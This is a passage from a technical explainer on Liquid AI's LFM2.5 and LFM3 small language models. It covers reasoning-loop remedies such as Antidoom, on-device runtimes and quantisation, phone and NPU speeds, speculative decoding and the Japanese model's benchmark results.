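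*Faster Reasoning at the Edge* describes the 25 versions in the final model's family tree as specialists that Liquid AI merged into a single model. But the company says it merged models repeatedly at different steps, so some of the 25 were probably products of earlier merges. Liquid AI has not said which merging method it used, nor has it published a comparison with a model trained on all the skills at once.

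Later models combined skills differently. For *LFM2.5-2.6B*, released in August, Liquid AI again trained specialists from a shared starting point, but used them as teachers instead of merging their parameters. The student model wrote its own answer to each prompt, and the specialist for that subject gave feedback on every token. This feedback is much more detailed than a single right-or-wrong reward for an answer thousands of tokens long. In January, the company had tried a similar method with teachers that split text into tokens differently, but saw no significant benefit. LFM3's training includes a stage of reinforcement learning on many subjects at once, which Liquid AI had avoided in January because skills could interfere with each other.

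### Doom loops

A reasoning model sometimes repeats the same passage until it fills its context without reaching an answer, a failure that developers call a doom loop. At the 70 tokens a second that Liquid AI reports on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, the Thinking model would take nearly eight minutes to fill its 32,768-token context this way.

Liquid AI measured how often this happened after each stage of training:

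| Stage | Share of answers that looped |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| Preference alignment | 4.32% |
| RLVR | 0.36% |

Fine-tuning on good examples barely reduced looping, even though, as Labonne notes, the examples contained no loops. Training only on good answers never includes the model's own loops, so it provides no signal to avoid them.

Preference alignment trained the model to avoid loops by making a looping answer the rejected one in its pair. One of the six candidate answers came from greedy decoding, which makes loops more likely. This stage removed more than two thirds of the loops.

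During reinforcement learning, Liquid AI added a penalty for repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Labonne points out that the ordinary reward also discourages loops, because an answer that never finishes can't be correct. But Liquid AI also excluded some answers that hit the length limit from training, a technique called overlong masking. Looping answers excluded this way would not have been penalized for being unfinished, which makes the repetition penalty more useful.

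The 0.36 percent rate is hard to interpret for everyday use. Liquid AI calls the test prompts representative, while Labonne describes them as difficult tasks from several benchmarks. Neither gives the length limit or the rule for detecting a loop. If the rate applied to each step of an agent's work, a job with 100 steps would have a 30 percent chance of at least one loop. Ordinary steps are probably easier than the test prompts, but software that runs the model unattended still needs a limit on output length.

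Other small models also get stuck in loops. Labonne reports a loop rate above 50 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B when it reasons about difficult tasks, but the figure doesn't come from a controlled comparison with LFM2.5.

### Antidoom

In July 2026, Liquid AI published Antidoom, a more targeted remedy that changes the model's preferences at the token where a loop begins.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* attributes loops to three causes that work together. When the model is stuck, it produces words it has learned to favour, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Each repetition makes the next one more likely. Greedy or nearly greedy decoding then keeps picking the most probable token, so the model can't leave the loop.

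A loop takes hold quickly as the chance of repeating each token rises. If each token of a 20-token passage has a 90 percent chance of following the previous wording, the model repeats the whole passage with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. At 99.9 percent per token, the probability is 98 percent, and adding randomness to the choice of tokens hardly helps.

Antidoom has the model answer prompts that tend to cause loops. The software looks for a passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters, then finds the first token of the first repetition. It labels that token as rejected and labels up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions at that point as chosen.

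Training then raises the scores of the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one at that single position. Using many alternatives prevents any one of them from becoming dominant in place of the rejected token. The method also keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values, so the model's general behaviour changes little.

In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the tokens that most often started a loop were " the" (11.4 percent) and " So" (4.5 percent). Suppressing these words too strongly makes the model reason worse, so the software limits how often any one token appears as the rejected choice.

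| Model | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B, early version | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, greedy decoding | 22.9% | 1% |

Benchmark scores rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes the increase for its own model entirely to fewer loops, since the training taught no new mathematics or code. Collecting the examples took about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs, and training took one or two hours on a single GPU. Training for too long damaged the model and often created new loops, so the company stopped when the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35 percent of cases.

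With most loops gone, both models did better at low temperatures, where a model picks its tokens less randomly. Developers often run reasoning models at higher temperatures to let them explore, but this result suggests that part of the usual benefit of randomness came from avoiding loops.

Liquid AI tested the 1.2B Thinking model at a temperature of 0.6 but recommends 0.05 to users. Lower temperatures encourage loops, so the published scores may not match what users get. The model card also recommends a repetition penalty of 1.05, which makes the model slightly less likely to pick tokens it has already used. The Antidoom post calls such penalties a "band-aid" that can make answers worse. Even so, the card for LFM2.5-2.6B, released the month after Antidoom, recommends a stronger penalty of 1.1.

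### What does the reasoning cost in time?

At 70 tokens a second, the phone needs 3,000/70 = 43 seconds to write a 3,000-token reasoning trace before it begins the answer. Instruct would finish a 100-token answer in under a second and a half. A student with a hard algebra problem may be happy to wait 43 seconds, but a driver who wants to change the radio station won't be.

In the same 43 seconds, Instruct could write 30 answers of 100 tokens each, which may be a better use of the time if a program can pick out a correct one.

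Cutting the reasoning short can ruin the result. In *LFM-1B-Math*, Liquid AI tested small reasoning models on GPQA and four sets of mathematics problems, with up to about 32,000 tokens per answer and then with about 4,000. These are the average scores in percent:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | 59.0 | 23.4 |
| LFM-1.3B after fine-tuning on long traces | 59.9 | 30.1 |
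| The same LFM after reinforcement learning for shorter traces | 56.9 | 47.0 |

At the Thinking model's speed on the Samsung phone, 4,000 tokens take almost a minute. The reinforcement learning for this older model rewarded correct answers more when they were shorter than the other correct answers in their group. This training lowered scores by 3 points under a generous token limit and raised them by 17 under a tight one. Liquid AI had first tried fine-tuning on reasoning traces cut to fit within 3,000 tokens, which shortened the responses but didn't improve scores under the tight limit.

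The Thinking model builds on these experiments, and Liquid AI says the model uses fewer tokens than Qwen3-1.7B. The company has not published the model's scores under a 4,000-token limit, which would be more useful to a phone developer than scores with the full context.

The speed of 70 tokens a second also applies to a four-bit version of the model. Rounding the parameters may hurt reasoning, because a small error early in a long trace can spoil everything after it. A developer who converted Liquid AI's Thinking model for LiteRT, software that runs models on phones, tested it on 100 GSM8K problems. It solved 81 percent at 16 bits per parameter, 77 percent at eight and 72 percent at four. With only 100 problems, the size of the loss is uncertain.

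### How soon did later models pass it?

Liquid AI's own models overtook the Thinking model within seven months, and LFM3 increased the lead in October:

| | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | LFM2.5-2.6B | LFM3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | January | August | October |
| Parameters | 1.17 billion | 2.69 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 28 trillion | 34 trillion | 22 trillion |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.86% | 57.78% | 63.37% |
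| IFBench | 44.85% | 60.48% | 73.03% |
| Multi-IF | 69.33% | 84.80% | 89.10% |

The scores for the two later models come from Liquid AI's LFM3 announcement. On GPQA, January's model and LFM3 differ by 25.5 points, or about 50 of the 198 questions, which is far too many to be due to luck. *LFM2.5-2.6B*, a page from the model gateway Opper, supports Liquid AI's score for the model in between by listing an independent GPQA score of 56 percent.

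The small gaps in this table mean less because Liquid AI's results for the same models changed between August and October. On Multi-IF, LFM2.5-2.6B rose from 80.07 to 84.80 percent and Qwen3.5-4B rose from 55.67 to 80.32 percent. This cut LFM2.5-2.6B's lead from 24 points to less than 5, with no announced change to either model. On IFBench, Qwen3.5-4B fell by 10 points while LFM2.5-2.6B gained one.

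LFM3-1.7B is about 45 percent larger than the Thinking model and has a new mix of layers. Liquid AI pretrained it on fewer tokens, but with considerably more mathematics and more scientific papers than LFM2 had. Supervised fine-tuning alone used 1.75 trillion tokens. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. But the results show that a model small enough for a phone can score well above 40 percent on GPQA, a level that neither Liquid AI's earlier mathematics model nor the Thinking model reached.

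LFM3 scored 0.5 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, far better than the −33.17 for LFM2.5-2.6B. The improvement did not come from storing many more facts, since LFM3 answered only 7.07 percent of questions correctly, compared with 8.75 percent for LFM2.5-2.6B. It scored higher because it gave wrong answers to under 7 percent of the questions and declined to answer most of the rest.

Reasoning also became the default. LFM2.5-2.6B always reasons before it answers, and so does Liquid AI's 24B model, unlike its LFM2 predecessor. According to Wei et al., LFM3-1.7B reasons unless the user turns reasoning off, so developers no longer have to choose between two models as they did in January.

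## How are the models run on a phone or laptop, and how fast are they?

A developer who wants to run LFM2.5 starts by choosing a file. Liquid AI publishes its 1.2B text models in four formats, and the format largely determines which software (the runtime) can load them:

| Format | Runtime | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16-bit parameters | Transformers, vLLM | Fine-tuning, or serving many users from a GPU |
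| GGUF | llama.cpp and apps such as Ollama and LM Studio | CPUs in phones and laptops |
| MLX | Apple's MLX | Macs |
| ONNX | ONNX Runtime | Chips from many makers |

Liquid AI also offers its own toolkit, LEAP, which lets an iOS or Android app load a model with a few lines of code. Running the models on an NPU requires software from a partner, such as Nexa AI for Qualcomm's chips or FastFlowLM for AMD's. The instructions in vLLM's *LiquidAI/LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* call for a GPU with at least 8 gigabytes of memory, so vLLM suits a company's server better than a phone.

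GGUF files come at several levels of precision, and the best choice depends on the device. An outside group converted the Instruct model for LiteRT-LM, Google's runtime for phones. According to litert-community's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct*, the four-bit version generates about 31 tokens a second on a Pixel 8a, a mid-range phone, and the eight-bit version about 19. On an Apple M4 Max laptop, the eight-bit version is slightly faster, at 101 tokens a second compared with 91 for the four-bit version. The four-bit version solved 72 of 100 school mathematics problems, the eight-bit version 81 and the 16-bit original 79. With so few problems, the drop at four bits could be chance, but the four-bit version has no speed advantage on the laptop to justify the risk.

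"Four-bit" also covers several ways of rounding a model's weights. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B sort requests into 151 categories. The model scored 0.54 out of 1 in llama.cpp's four-bit format and 0.35 in the default four-bit format of MNN, Alibaba's phone runtime. They didn't test LFM2.5, but the result is a good reason to test the exact model file that an app will use.

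LFM2.5's convolutions can cause problems in software written for ordinary transformers. LiteRT-LM can run the model only on the CPU, because its GPU code doesn't support this mixture of layers. The people who converted the model also had to patch the standard export tool, which saved the convolutions' short memory from the padding at the end of the prompt and so corrupted the first token of nearly every reply.

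The runtime then has to put the conversation in the format used to train the model. This format, called the chat template, puts markers around each turn and labels it as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Most runtimes apply the template automatically.

Developers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, but Liquid AI's official recommendations conflict. Its model card gives 0.1, and vLLM's *LFM2.5 1.2B Instruct* repeats that value. Its LEAP settings use 0.3, according to *LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct-GGUF*, a page from the developers of NobodyWho, another runtime.

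### One tool call, from request to reply

Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant for the status of candidate 12345. Liquid AI's *Tool Use* works through this example for the Instruct model:

1. The app describes the available function, `get_candidate_status`, in the system prompt. The description is in JSON and specifies that the function needs a candidate's ID.
2. The model reads the description and the question. Instead of answering, it writes `[get_candidate_status(candidate_id="12345")]` between two special markers.
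3. The app finds the call between the markers, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as a tool's turn. The result shows that the candidate has an interview scheduled.
4. The app runs the model again on the longer conversation, and the model tells the recruiter about the interview.

The model only writes text and the app does everything else, so the app can check the call or ask the user for permission before running it.

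The template can break this exchange. The original template included only the ordinary text of the assistant's turns, but many runtimes keep tool calls in a separate field. When such a runtime rebuilt the conversation for step 4, the model's call was missing, so the model sometimes made it again. NobodyWho released files with a corrected template and ran them through 14 tool-calling tests. The eight-bit and 16-bit versions passed all 14. The four-bit version passed 12 and made duplicate calls in the other two, but 14 tests are too few to be confident that the rounding caused the duplicates.

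Long lists of tools also take time to process. A hundred descriptions of 100 tokens each make a 10,000-token prompt, which a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra would need at least 30 seconds to process on its CPU. A runtime can store the result and reuse it as long as the start of the prompt doesn't change. For LFM3, Liquid AI added a way to load only a search tool at first and fetch other descriptions when the model requests them. LFM3 also writes tool calls in a different, XML-like format, so an app switching from LFM2.5 needs a new parser.

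### Fine-tuning

Liquid AI recommends fine-tuning the models for each use and provides example notebooks for two free toolkits, Unsloth and TRL. The notebooks cover further pretraining, imitation of example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning.

Most of them use LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. One of the model's 2,048 × 2,048 tables holds 4.2 million parameters. LoRA might correct it with the product of a 2,048 × 16 table and a 16 × 2,048 table, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many. Training so few numbers greatly reduces the memory needed. The developer trains on the 16-bit version, adds the corrections to the parameters and then converts the result to a four-bit file for the phone.

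Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's score on a narrow task. In the 151-category test, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.54 to 0.89 at four bits. A fine-tuned model with 360 million parameters scored 0.77, slightly above the 0.74 of a 4-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

### How much memory does the model need?

Liquid AI's reported llama.cpp speeds are for models stored in a four-bit format called Q4_0. This format groups the parameters into blocks of 32 and adds one 16-bit number per block, which is used to recover the approximate original values. Each parameter therefore takes (32 × 4 + 16)/32 = 4.5 bits, and 1.17 billion parameters take about 660 megabytes.

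The output layer and the KV cache explain most of the gap between this figure and the 719 megabytes that Liquid AI measured on the Galaxy S25 Ultra. According to Li and colleagues, llama.cpp keeps the output layer of a four-bit file at six bits. In LFM2.5 this layer is the vocabulary table, so the extra precision adds about 35 megabytes. The KV cache for 1,100 tokens adds another 14, which leaves about 10 megabytes for intermediate results.

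Total memory use grows with the text because the cache does. Liquid AI says in its post on the Thinking model that the model fits within 900 megabytes on a phone. By the same arithmetic, this holds for ordinary chats, but the longest reasoning traces would exceed that limit unless the runtime compresses the cache. Without compression, memory use would pass 900 megabytes at about 16,000 tokens and reach 1.1 gigabytes at the full 32,768-token context.

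NPU software often needs more memory. Nexa AI's version of the model takes 0.9 gigabytes on Qualcomm's chips. On AMD's chips, FastFlowLM's version takes 1.6 gigabytes, including space for the full context, while AMD's own software takes 4 gigabytes, of which the runtime uses 3.

### The launch speeds

Liquid AI measured each device with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and an answer of 100. The last column adds up the two stages:

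| Device | Processor | Model | Prefill, tokens/s | Decode, tokens/s | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra | CPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 335 | 70 | 4.4 s |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra | CPU | Qwen3-1.7B | 181 | 40 | 8.0 s |
| Asus ROG Phone 9 Pro | NPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 4,391 | 82 | 1.4 s |
| Laptop, AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | CPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 2,975 | 116 | 1.2 s |
| Laptop, AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | CPU | Qwen3-1.7B | 2,008 | 62 | 2.1 s |
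| Laptop, Snapdragon X Elite | NPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 2,591 | 63 | 2.0 s |
| Industrial device, Dragonwing IQ9 | NPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 2,143 | 53 | 2.4 s |

On the Samsung phone's CPU, two thirds of LFM2.5's 4.4 seconds pass before the first word appears.

The model card for Thinking lists 239 tokens a second on an "AMD CPU", about double the laptop speed in this table. That figure almost certainly comes from the Ryzen AI Max 395, a larger and more expensive chip than the HX 370. Liquid AI's January 20 post lists 235 tokens a second for the Max chip's CPU. The Max chip's connection to memory is twice as wide as the HX 370's, which matters most during decode. A buyer with an ordinary AMD laptop can expect the table's lower figure at best.

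### Why does an NPU help more with reading than with writing?

The two phones in the table have nearly the same Qualcomm chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite. The NPU processes the prompt 13 times as fast as the CPU, but generates text only 17 percent faster.

Arithmetic speed limits prefill, and a 1,000-token prompt takes about 2.3 trillion operations. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.5 trillion operations a second for phone CPUs and over 15 trillion for recent NPUs, although the NPU figure is for simpler 8-bit numbers.

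Memory bandwidth limits decode speed. LFM2.5 reads about 700 megabytes of parameters for each token, so generating 70 tokens a second takes roughly 49 gigabytes a second. Cai and colleagues measured a limit of 57 to 60 gigabytes a second for the CPUs and GPUs in recent Snapdragon phones, so LFM2.5 already uses over four fifths of the available bandwidth. The NPU reached only 39.7 gigabytes a second by its direct route to memory. It has a faster route, but programmers find it hard to use.

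Cai and colleagues tested five other models on four phones and found that CPUs usually generated text fastest and NPUs slowest. Nexa AI's 82 tokens a second is faster than their results would predict, perhaps because its software uses the faster route. The launch table's comparison also involves two different phones and two runtimes, so it doesn't prove that the NPU generates text faster.

An NPU can be slower than a CPU at both processing prompts and generating text. On AMD's HX 370, the CPU runs LFM2.5 about twice as fast as the NPU does with FastFlowLM, processing 2,975 prompt tokens a second against 1,487 and generating 116 against 57. The NPU may still be the better choice for background tasks, because it leaves the CPU free and usually needs less power. It also slows only slightly on long texts. Liquid AI reports 52 tokens a second with 16,000 tokens of context and 46 with the full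 32,768.

Speed depends as much on the software as on the chip. In one of Cai and colleagues' comparisons, Qualcomm's own runtime processed 1,464 prompt tokens a second on an NPU and llama.cpp processed 115, because llama.cpp didn't use the part of the NPU built for large multiplications. Some of the fastest set-ups round the intermediate results as well as the parameters. This more than doubled the speed but worsened Llama models' perplexity by 5 to 21 percent. Liquid AI gives no benchmark scores for the NPU versions of LFM2.5, so a developer can't tell whether their speed also comes with lower quality.

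### Is LFM2.5 the fastest model of its size?

Liquid AI says the Thinking model has "the fastest inference speed" for its size. The launch table doesn't establish this for the shared design, because it compares LFM2.5 only with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 47 percent more parameters. If decode speed depended on size alone, Qwen would generate about 48 tokens a second on the Samsung phone, but it generates 40. So most of LFM2.5's lead comes from being smaller, and the rest plausibly comes from its design.

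LFM2 was already this fast before January. The *LFM2 Technical Report* gives 335 and 69.8 tokens a second for LFM2-1.2B on a Galaxy S25, the same as LFM2.5 to within rounding, as expected from two models with identical layers.

That report also includes closer rivals, and Google's Gemma 3 1B is faster than LFM2-1.2B on most measures:

| | LFM2-1.2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, reading 1,000 / 4,000 tokens | 335 / 222 | 377 / 295 |
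| Phone, writing after 1,000 / 4,000 tokens | 69.8 / 55.5 | 67.5 / 67.1 |
| Laptop, reading 1,000 / 4,000 tokens | 2,784 / 2,302 | 3,972 / 3,809 |
| Laptop, writing after 1,000 / 4,000 tokens | 99.7 / 89.0 | 103.6 / 99.3 |

Gemma is faster in seven of the eight comparisons. The phone would need about 15 seconds to read 4,000 tokens and write 100 with Gemma, and about 20 with LFM2. Liquid AI acknowledges in the report that Gemma is the strongest rival of this size for speed, but Gemma isn't in the January speed table. Gemma scores far lower than LFM2.5 on most of the launch benchmarks, so Liquid AI can fairly claim an unusually good combination of speed and quality, but not the highest speed.

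Small differences between speed tables mean little. Qwen3-1.7B processed prompts at 140 tokens a second on the Galaxy S25 in December and 181 on the S25 Ultra in January, although the model hadn't changed and the two phones have nearly the same chip.

### Other phones, heat and battery

The launch speeds come from expensive phones. LFM2.5 generates text less than half as fast on the Pixel 8a as on the Galaxy S25 Ultra, though the two tests used different runtimes. Cheap phones are far slower. When Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B on four Android phones with llama.cpp, it generated 72 tokens a second on a OnePlus 15 and 1.7 on a Redmi 9A, a budget phone with 4 gigabytes of memory. LFM2-1.2B runs at about the same speed as Qwen3-0.6B on the Galaxy S25. If the two models also match on the Redmi, the request that takes 4.4 seconds on the Samsung would take about six minutes.

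A setting that speeds up a model on one phone can slow it down on another. Moving prompt reading from the CPU to the GPU made it 5.4 times faster on the OnePlus 15 but 7.4 times slower on the older OnePlus 8 Pro. Li and colleagues tried 364 combinations of model, precision, runtime and processor. Of these, 76 failed to run, and more than half of those failures had causes that don't appear on any specification sheet.

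Phones also slow down as they heat up, because they have no fans. A test with one short request doesn't capture this. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly and found that its speed fell by 15 percent on a Galaxy S24 Ultra and by 41.5 percent on an iPhone. The Samsung test kept the display off and the contexts short. In earlier runs without these settings, Android forced the GPU down to its lowest speed. With a similar slowdown, LFM2.5 would drop from 70 tokens a second to between 41 and 60, which would matter for an agent that works for minutes but hardly for a single question.

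Liquid AI published no battery measurements with the January models. The nearest figure comes from earlier tests cited in *AgentStop* (2026), in which Google's Gemma 2B used about 0.1 percent of an iPhone 14 Pro's battery per 100 tokens generated. At that rate, a 3,000-token reasoning trace would use 3 percent. LFM2.5 is about half the size and newer phones are more efficient, so it probably uses less. Better settings could reduce battery use further. Cai and colleagues cut energy use by up to 40 percent just by tuning the CPU's frequency.

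The most systematic phone tests of the family appeared in August. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) combines its own quality scores with speeds on an iPhone 17 Pro, all for models at four bits or fewer. The speed measurements aren't fully independent, because Liquid AI built the test and ran it in a climate-controlled room, but Artificial Analysis checked the method and the software is open source.

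LFM2.5-2.6B and Nanbeige4.2-3B tied for the highest average score, 63, but LFM2.5-2.6B took 8.0 seconds to process 1,024 tokens and generate 256, while Nanbeige4.2-3B took 21.4 seconds. However, this fixed-length timing doesn't account for the long reasoning LFM2.5-2.6B generates before it answers. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to what the phone could generate in a minute, LFM2.5-2.6B's score fell to 38. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which uses only about a billion parameters per token, came first with 47.

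### Faster writing with DSpark

Decoding is limited by memory, so one way to speed it up is to get several tokens from each pass through the parameters. In August, Liquid AI released helper models that do this for three LFM2.5 models, using a method called DSpark.

The helper for the 1.2B Instruct model has 296 million parameters and drafts nine tokens ahead. The main model checks all nine in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt. If the first four match the main model's own predictions but the fifth doesn't, the main model keeps the four and replaces the fifth with its own, so one pass yields five tokens instead of one. With greedy decoding, the text is the same as the main model would generate alone.

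Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-DSpark* reports these average speeds over five sets of tasks, in tokens a second:

| Model | M4 Max MacBook Pro | NVIDIA H100 (data-centre GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 138 → 350 (2.5 times) | 656 → 1,384 (2.1 times) |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 61 → 139 (2.3 times) | 323 → 864 (2.7 times) |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 90 → 106 (1.2 times) | 418 → 1,074 (2.5 times) |

The 1.2B model gained about five tokens per pass but ran only 2.5 times as fast, because drafting and checking also take time. Predictable text benefits most. On the MacBook, the speed-up was 2.9 times for short Python exercises and 1.7 times for open-ended conversation. For LFM2.5-2.6B, DSpark cut the time for function calls by 57 percent on average.

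The 8B model gains little on the MacBook because it is a mixture of experts, so checking several tokens together means fetching more of the model. Liquid AI also blames llama.cpp's current code for running mixture-of-experts models on Apple's GPUs.

None of these results comes from a phone, and the MacBook tests used 16-bit parameters and experimental code. Fetching parameters takes less time with a four-bit model, so drafting can save less time. A phone's CPU also has little spare capacity for arithmetic. At the Galaxy S25 Ultra's reading speed, checking ten tokens would take about 30 milliseconds, twice as long as writing one. If each check produced five tokens, the phone would write at most 170 tokens a second, or 2.4 times its normal speed, before counting drafting time.

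The helper also takes up about 590 megabytes of memory at 16 bits. This adds a quarter to the memory needed for the 16-bit main model, but would nearly double the memory needed for a four-bit one. Rounding the helper to four bits as well would reduce its size to about 170 megabytes, but it would be less accurate, so the main model might reject more of its drafts.

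## How much better is the Japanese model at Japanese?

LFM2.5-1.2B-JP has the same design and size as Instruct, so any advantage in Japanese comes from its training. In Liquid AI's January tests, it scored 16 points higher than Instruct on following instructions in Japanese, 9 points higher on school mathematics and 3 on general knowledge. A June revision scored higher still on all three.

### Why does Japanese need its own model?

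Small models learn less about languages that make up little of their training text. English made up 75 percent of LFM2's pretraining text, and nine other languages together made up 20 percent. *LFM2 Technical Report* lists Japanese among the six of those nine languages that were priorities but doesn't give its share of the text. Japanese made up about 3 percent of the fine-tuning examples, or roughly 150,000 of 5.39 million.

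*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026), a Liquid AI paper, reports how well an 8-billion-parameter LFM2 base model answered the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. It answered 62.3 percent correctly in English, 57.5 in Spanish, 53.5 in Japanese and 32.0 in Hindi. Guessing would give 25 percent. The smaller 1.2B model has even less capacity to divide between languages, so a Japanese developer can gain from a version that concentrates on two. Liquid AI lists only English and Japanese as the June model's languages.

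The vocabulary could be a second handicap. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, starts from bytes, and most Japanese characters take three bytes each, so 日本 ("Japan") is six bytes long. Developers build a vocabulary by repeatedly finding the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text and adding the joined pair as a new token. If the sample contains little Japanese, 日本 may remain six tokens. With enough Japanese, the bytes join into 日 and 本, which may then join into a single token. Each extra token requires another pass through the model when it writes.

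LFM2.5's vocabulary is small, at 65,536 tokens, but Liquid AI built it partly for Japanese. Smith and colleagues found that it needs 3 percent fewer tokens than Qwen3's vocabulary for the same Japanese text and 15 percent fewer than GPT-4o's, although both are more than twice as large. Gemma 3's vocabulary, which is four times the size of LFM2.5's, needs 10 percent fewer tokens than LFM2.5's. Because LFM2.5's vocabulary already handled Japanese well, the Japanese model kept it and was mainly needed to make up for the shortage of Japanese training.

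### The January scores

Liquid AI compared the model with three kinds of rival: its own Instruct model, general models from abroad and models made for Japanese. TinySwallow comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and Sarashina from a subsidiary of SoftBank. Gemma-2-Llama-Swallow is a version of Google's Gemma 2 that researchers in Tokyo trained further on Japanese. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-JP*, the model card, gives these scores in percent:

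| Model | M-IFEval (instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | JMMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-JP | 58.1 | 56.0 | 50.7 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 41.8 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.3 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 39.3 | 42.8 | 42.2 |
| TinySwallow-1.5B | 36.5 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| Gemma-2-Llama-Swallow-2B | 33.4 | 34.4 | 48.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26.3 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.1 | 25.2 | 34.0 |
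| Sarashina2.2-1B | 21.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 |

All three tests are in Japanese. The models used greedy decoding, and the prompts included no worked examples. For JMMLU, a Japanese version of the MMLU knowledge test, each model had to end its reply with a line giving the letter of its answer. M-IFEval used loose scoring.

The Japanese model's lead over Instruct is most convincing in instruction following. Even if the Japanese part of M-IFEval had only 150 prompts, a 16-point lead would be nearly three standard errors. The mathematics lead is less certain. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of 0.4 percent, which fits a set of 250 problems. If so, the Japanese model solved 140 and Instruct 117, a lead of about two standard errors. The 3-point lead on JMMLU is small but probably real, because the test has thousands of questions.

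Instruct already roughly matched TinySwallow on knowledge and mathematics, and it followed instructions better. So a general model with enough training can compete with a Japanese specialist of the same size, and Liquid AI's Japanese version started from a strong position.

Specialising may have reduced the model's skill in English. Hugging Face's *LFM2.5 1.2B JP* reports a test of the January model, converted for phones, on 100 English GSM8K problems. The model solved 63 percent at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 79 percent for Instruct in a test of its own phone conversion. If both tests used the same prompts, the gap is about two and a half standard errors. Rounding to four bits lowered the Japanese model's score to 55 percent. That drop alone could be chance, but Instruct lost a similar 7 points.

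### Training and context length

Liquid AI built the January model from LFM2.5-1.2B-Base, adding what it calls specialised Japanese training data. It has not disclosed how much data it used, where the data came from, or the balance between further pretraining and fine-tuning.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-JP-202606* lists 31.5 trillion training tokens for the June version, 3.5 trillion more than Base received. That increase is large for an adaptation, more than three times the tokens used in LFM2's mid-training. Liquid AI doesn't break the total down by language. The model's knowledge still ends in mid-2024.

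Liquid AI's documentation page *LFM2.5-1.2B-JP* gives the January model's context length as 32K tokens, while vLLM's *LiquidAI/LFM2.5-1.2B-JP* gives 128K. The larger number comes from a configuration value that tells software how many positions to allow, and it doesn't show that the model learned to use texts of that length. Liquid AI trained LFM2 on texts of up to 32,768 tokens and gives that figure for the June model too, so the safe limit for both versions is 32,768 tokens, or about 60,000 Japanese characters. Someone who follows vLLM's advice and raises the limit to 128K may get worse answers without an error message.

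### The June revision

Liquid AI released LFM2.5-1.2B-JP-202606 on June 5 with ten tests instead of three. The January model isn't in the new table, but five rivals have the same scores in both, to within rounding, on the three original tests. The January scores can therefore go beside the new ones:

| Test in Japanese | June JP | January JP | Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B | Granite-4.0-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
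| JMMLU (general knowledge) | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 33.9 |
| JMMLU-ProX (harder questions) | 36.2 | – | 31.4 | 30.8 | 15.3 |
| JCulture (Japanese culture) | 35.8 | – | 28.4 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| JGPQA (graduate science) | 28.7 | – | 31.7 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| M-IFEval (following rules) | 79.1 | 58.1 | 40.4 | 40.3 | 27.6 |
| JFBench (following one instruction) | 54.8 | – | 36.7 | 36.6 | 31.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.2 | 56.0 | 50.2 | 46.0 | 42.8 |
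| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 62.8 | – | 50.0 | 56.4 | 25.4 |
| HumanEval+ (short Python exercises) | 49.4 | – | 28.7 | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 48.0 | – | 46.3 | 52.5 | 50.6 |

The model again improved most at following instructions, by 21 points on M-IFEval. Part of that gain may be specific to the test, because the June model leads Instruct by 39 points on M-IFEval but by 18 on JFBench. JFBench gives only one instruction at a time, so it doesn't test whether the model can follow several at once. The 6-point gain on GSM8K could be chance, since Instruct's score on that test rose by more than 3 points between January and June with no announced change to the model.

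Liquid AI also averages the results over five areas: knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, code and tool use. The June model scores 53.1 and Qwen 44.8. Instruction following accounts for about two thirds of that lead.

Japanese training improved mathematics more than knowledge. Instruct solves 63.2 percent of MATH-500 in English but only 50.0 percent in Japanese. The June model closes almost the whole gap, solving 62.8 percent in Japanese. On the harder knowledge questions, Instruct scores 44.4 percent in English and 31.4 percent in Japanese, and the June model recovers only to 36.2 percent. The tests in the two languages may not match question for question, but the pattern is plausible, because Instruct could already do the mathematics and needed more practice doing it in Japanese, while storing more facts takes parameters.

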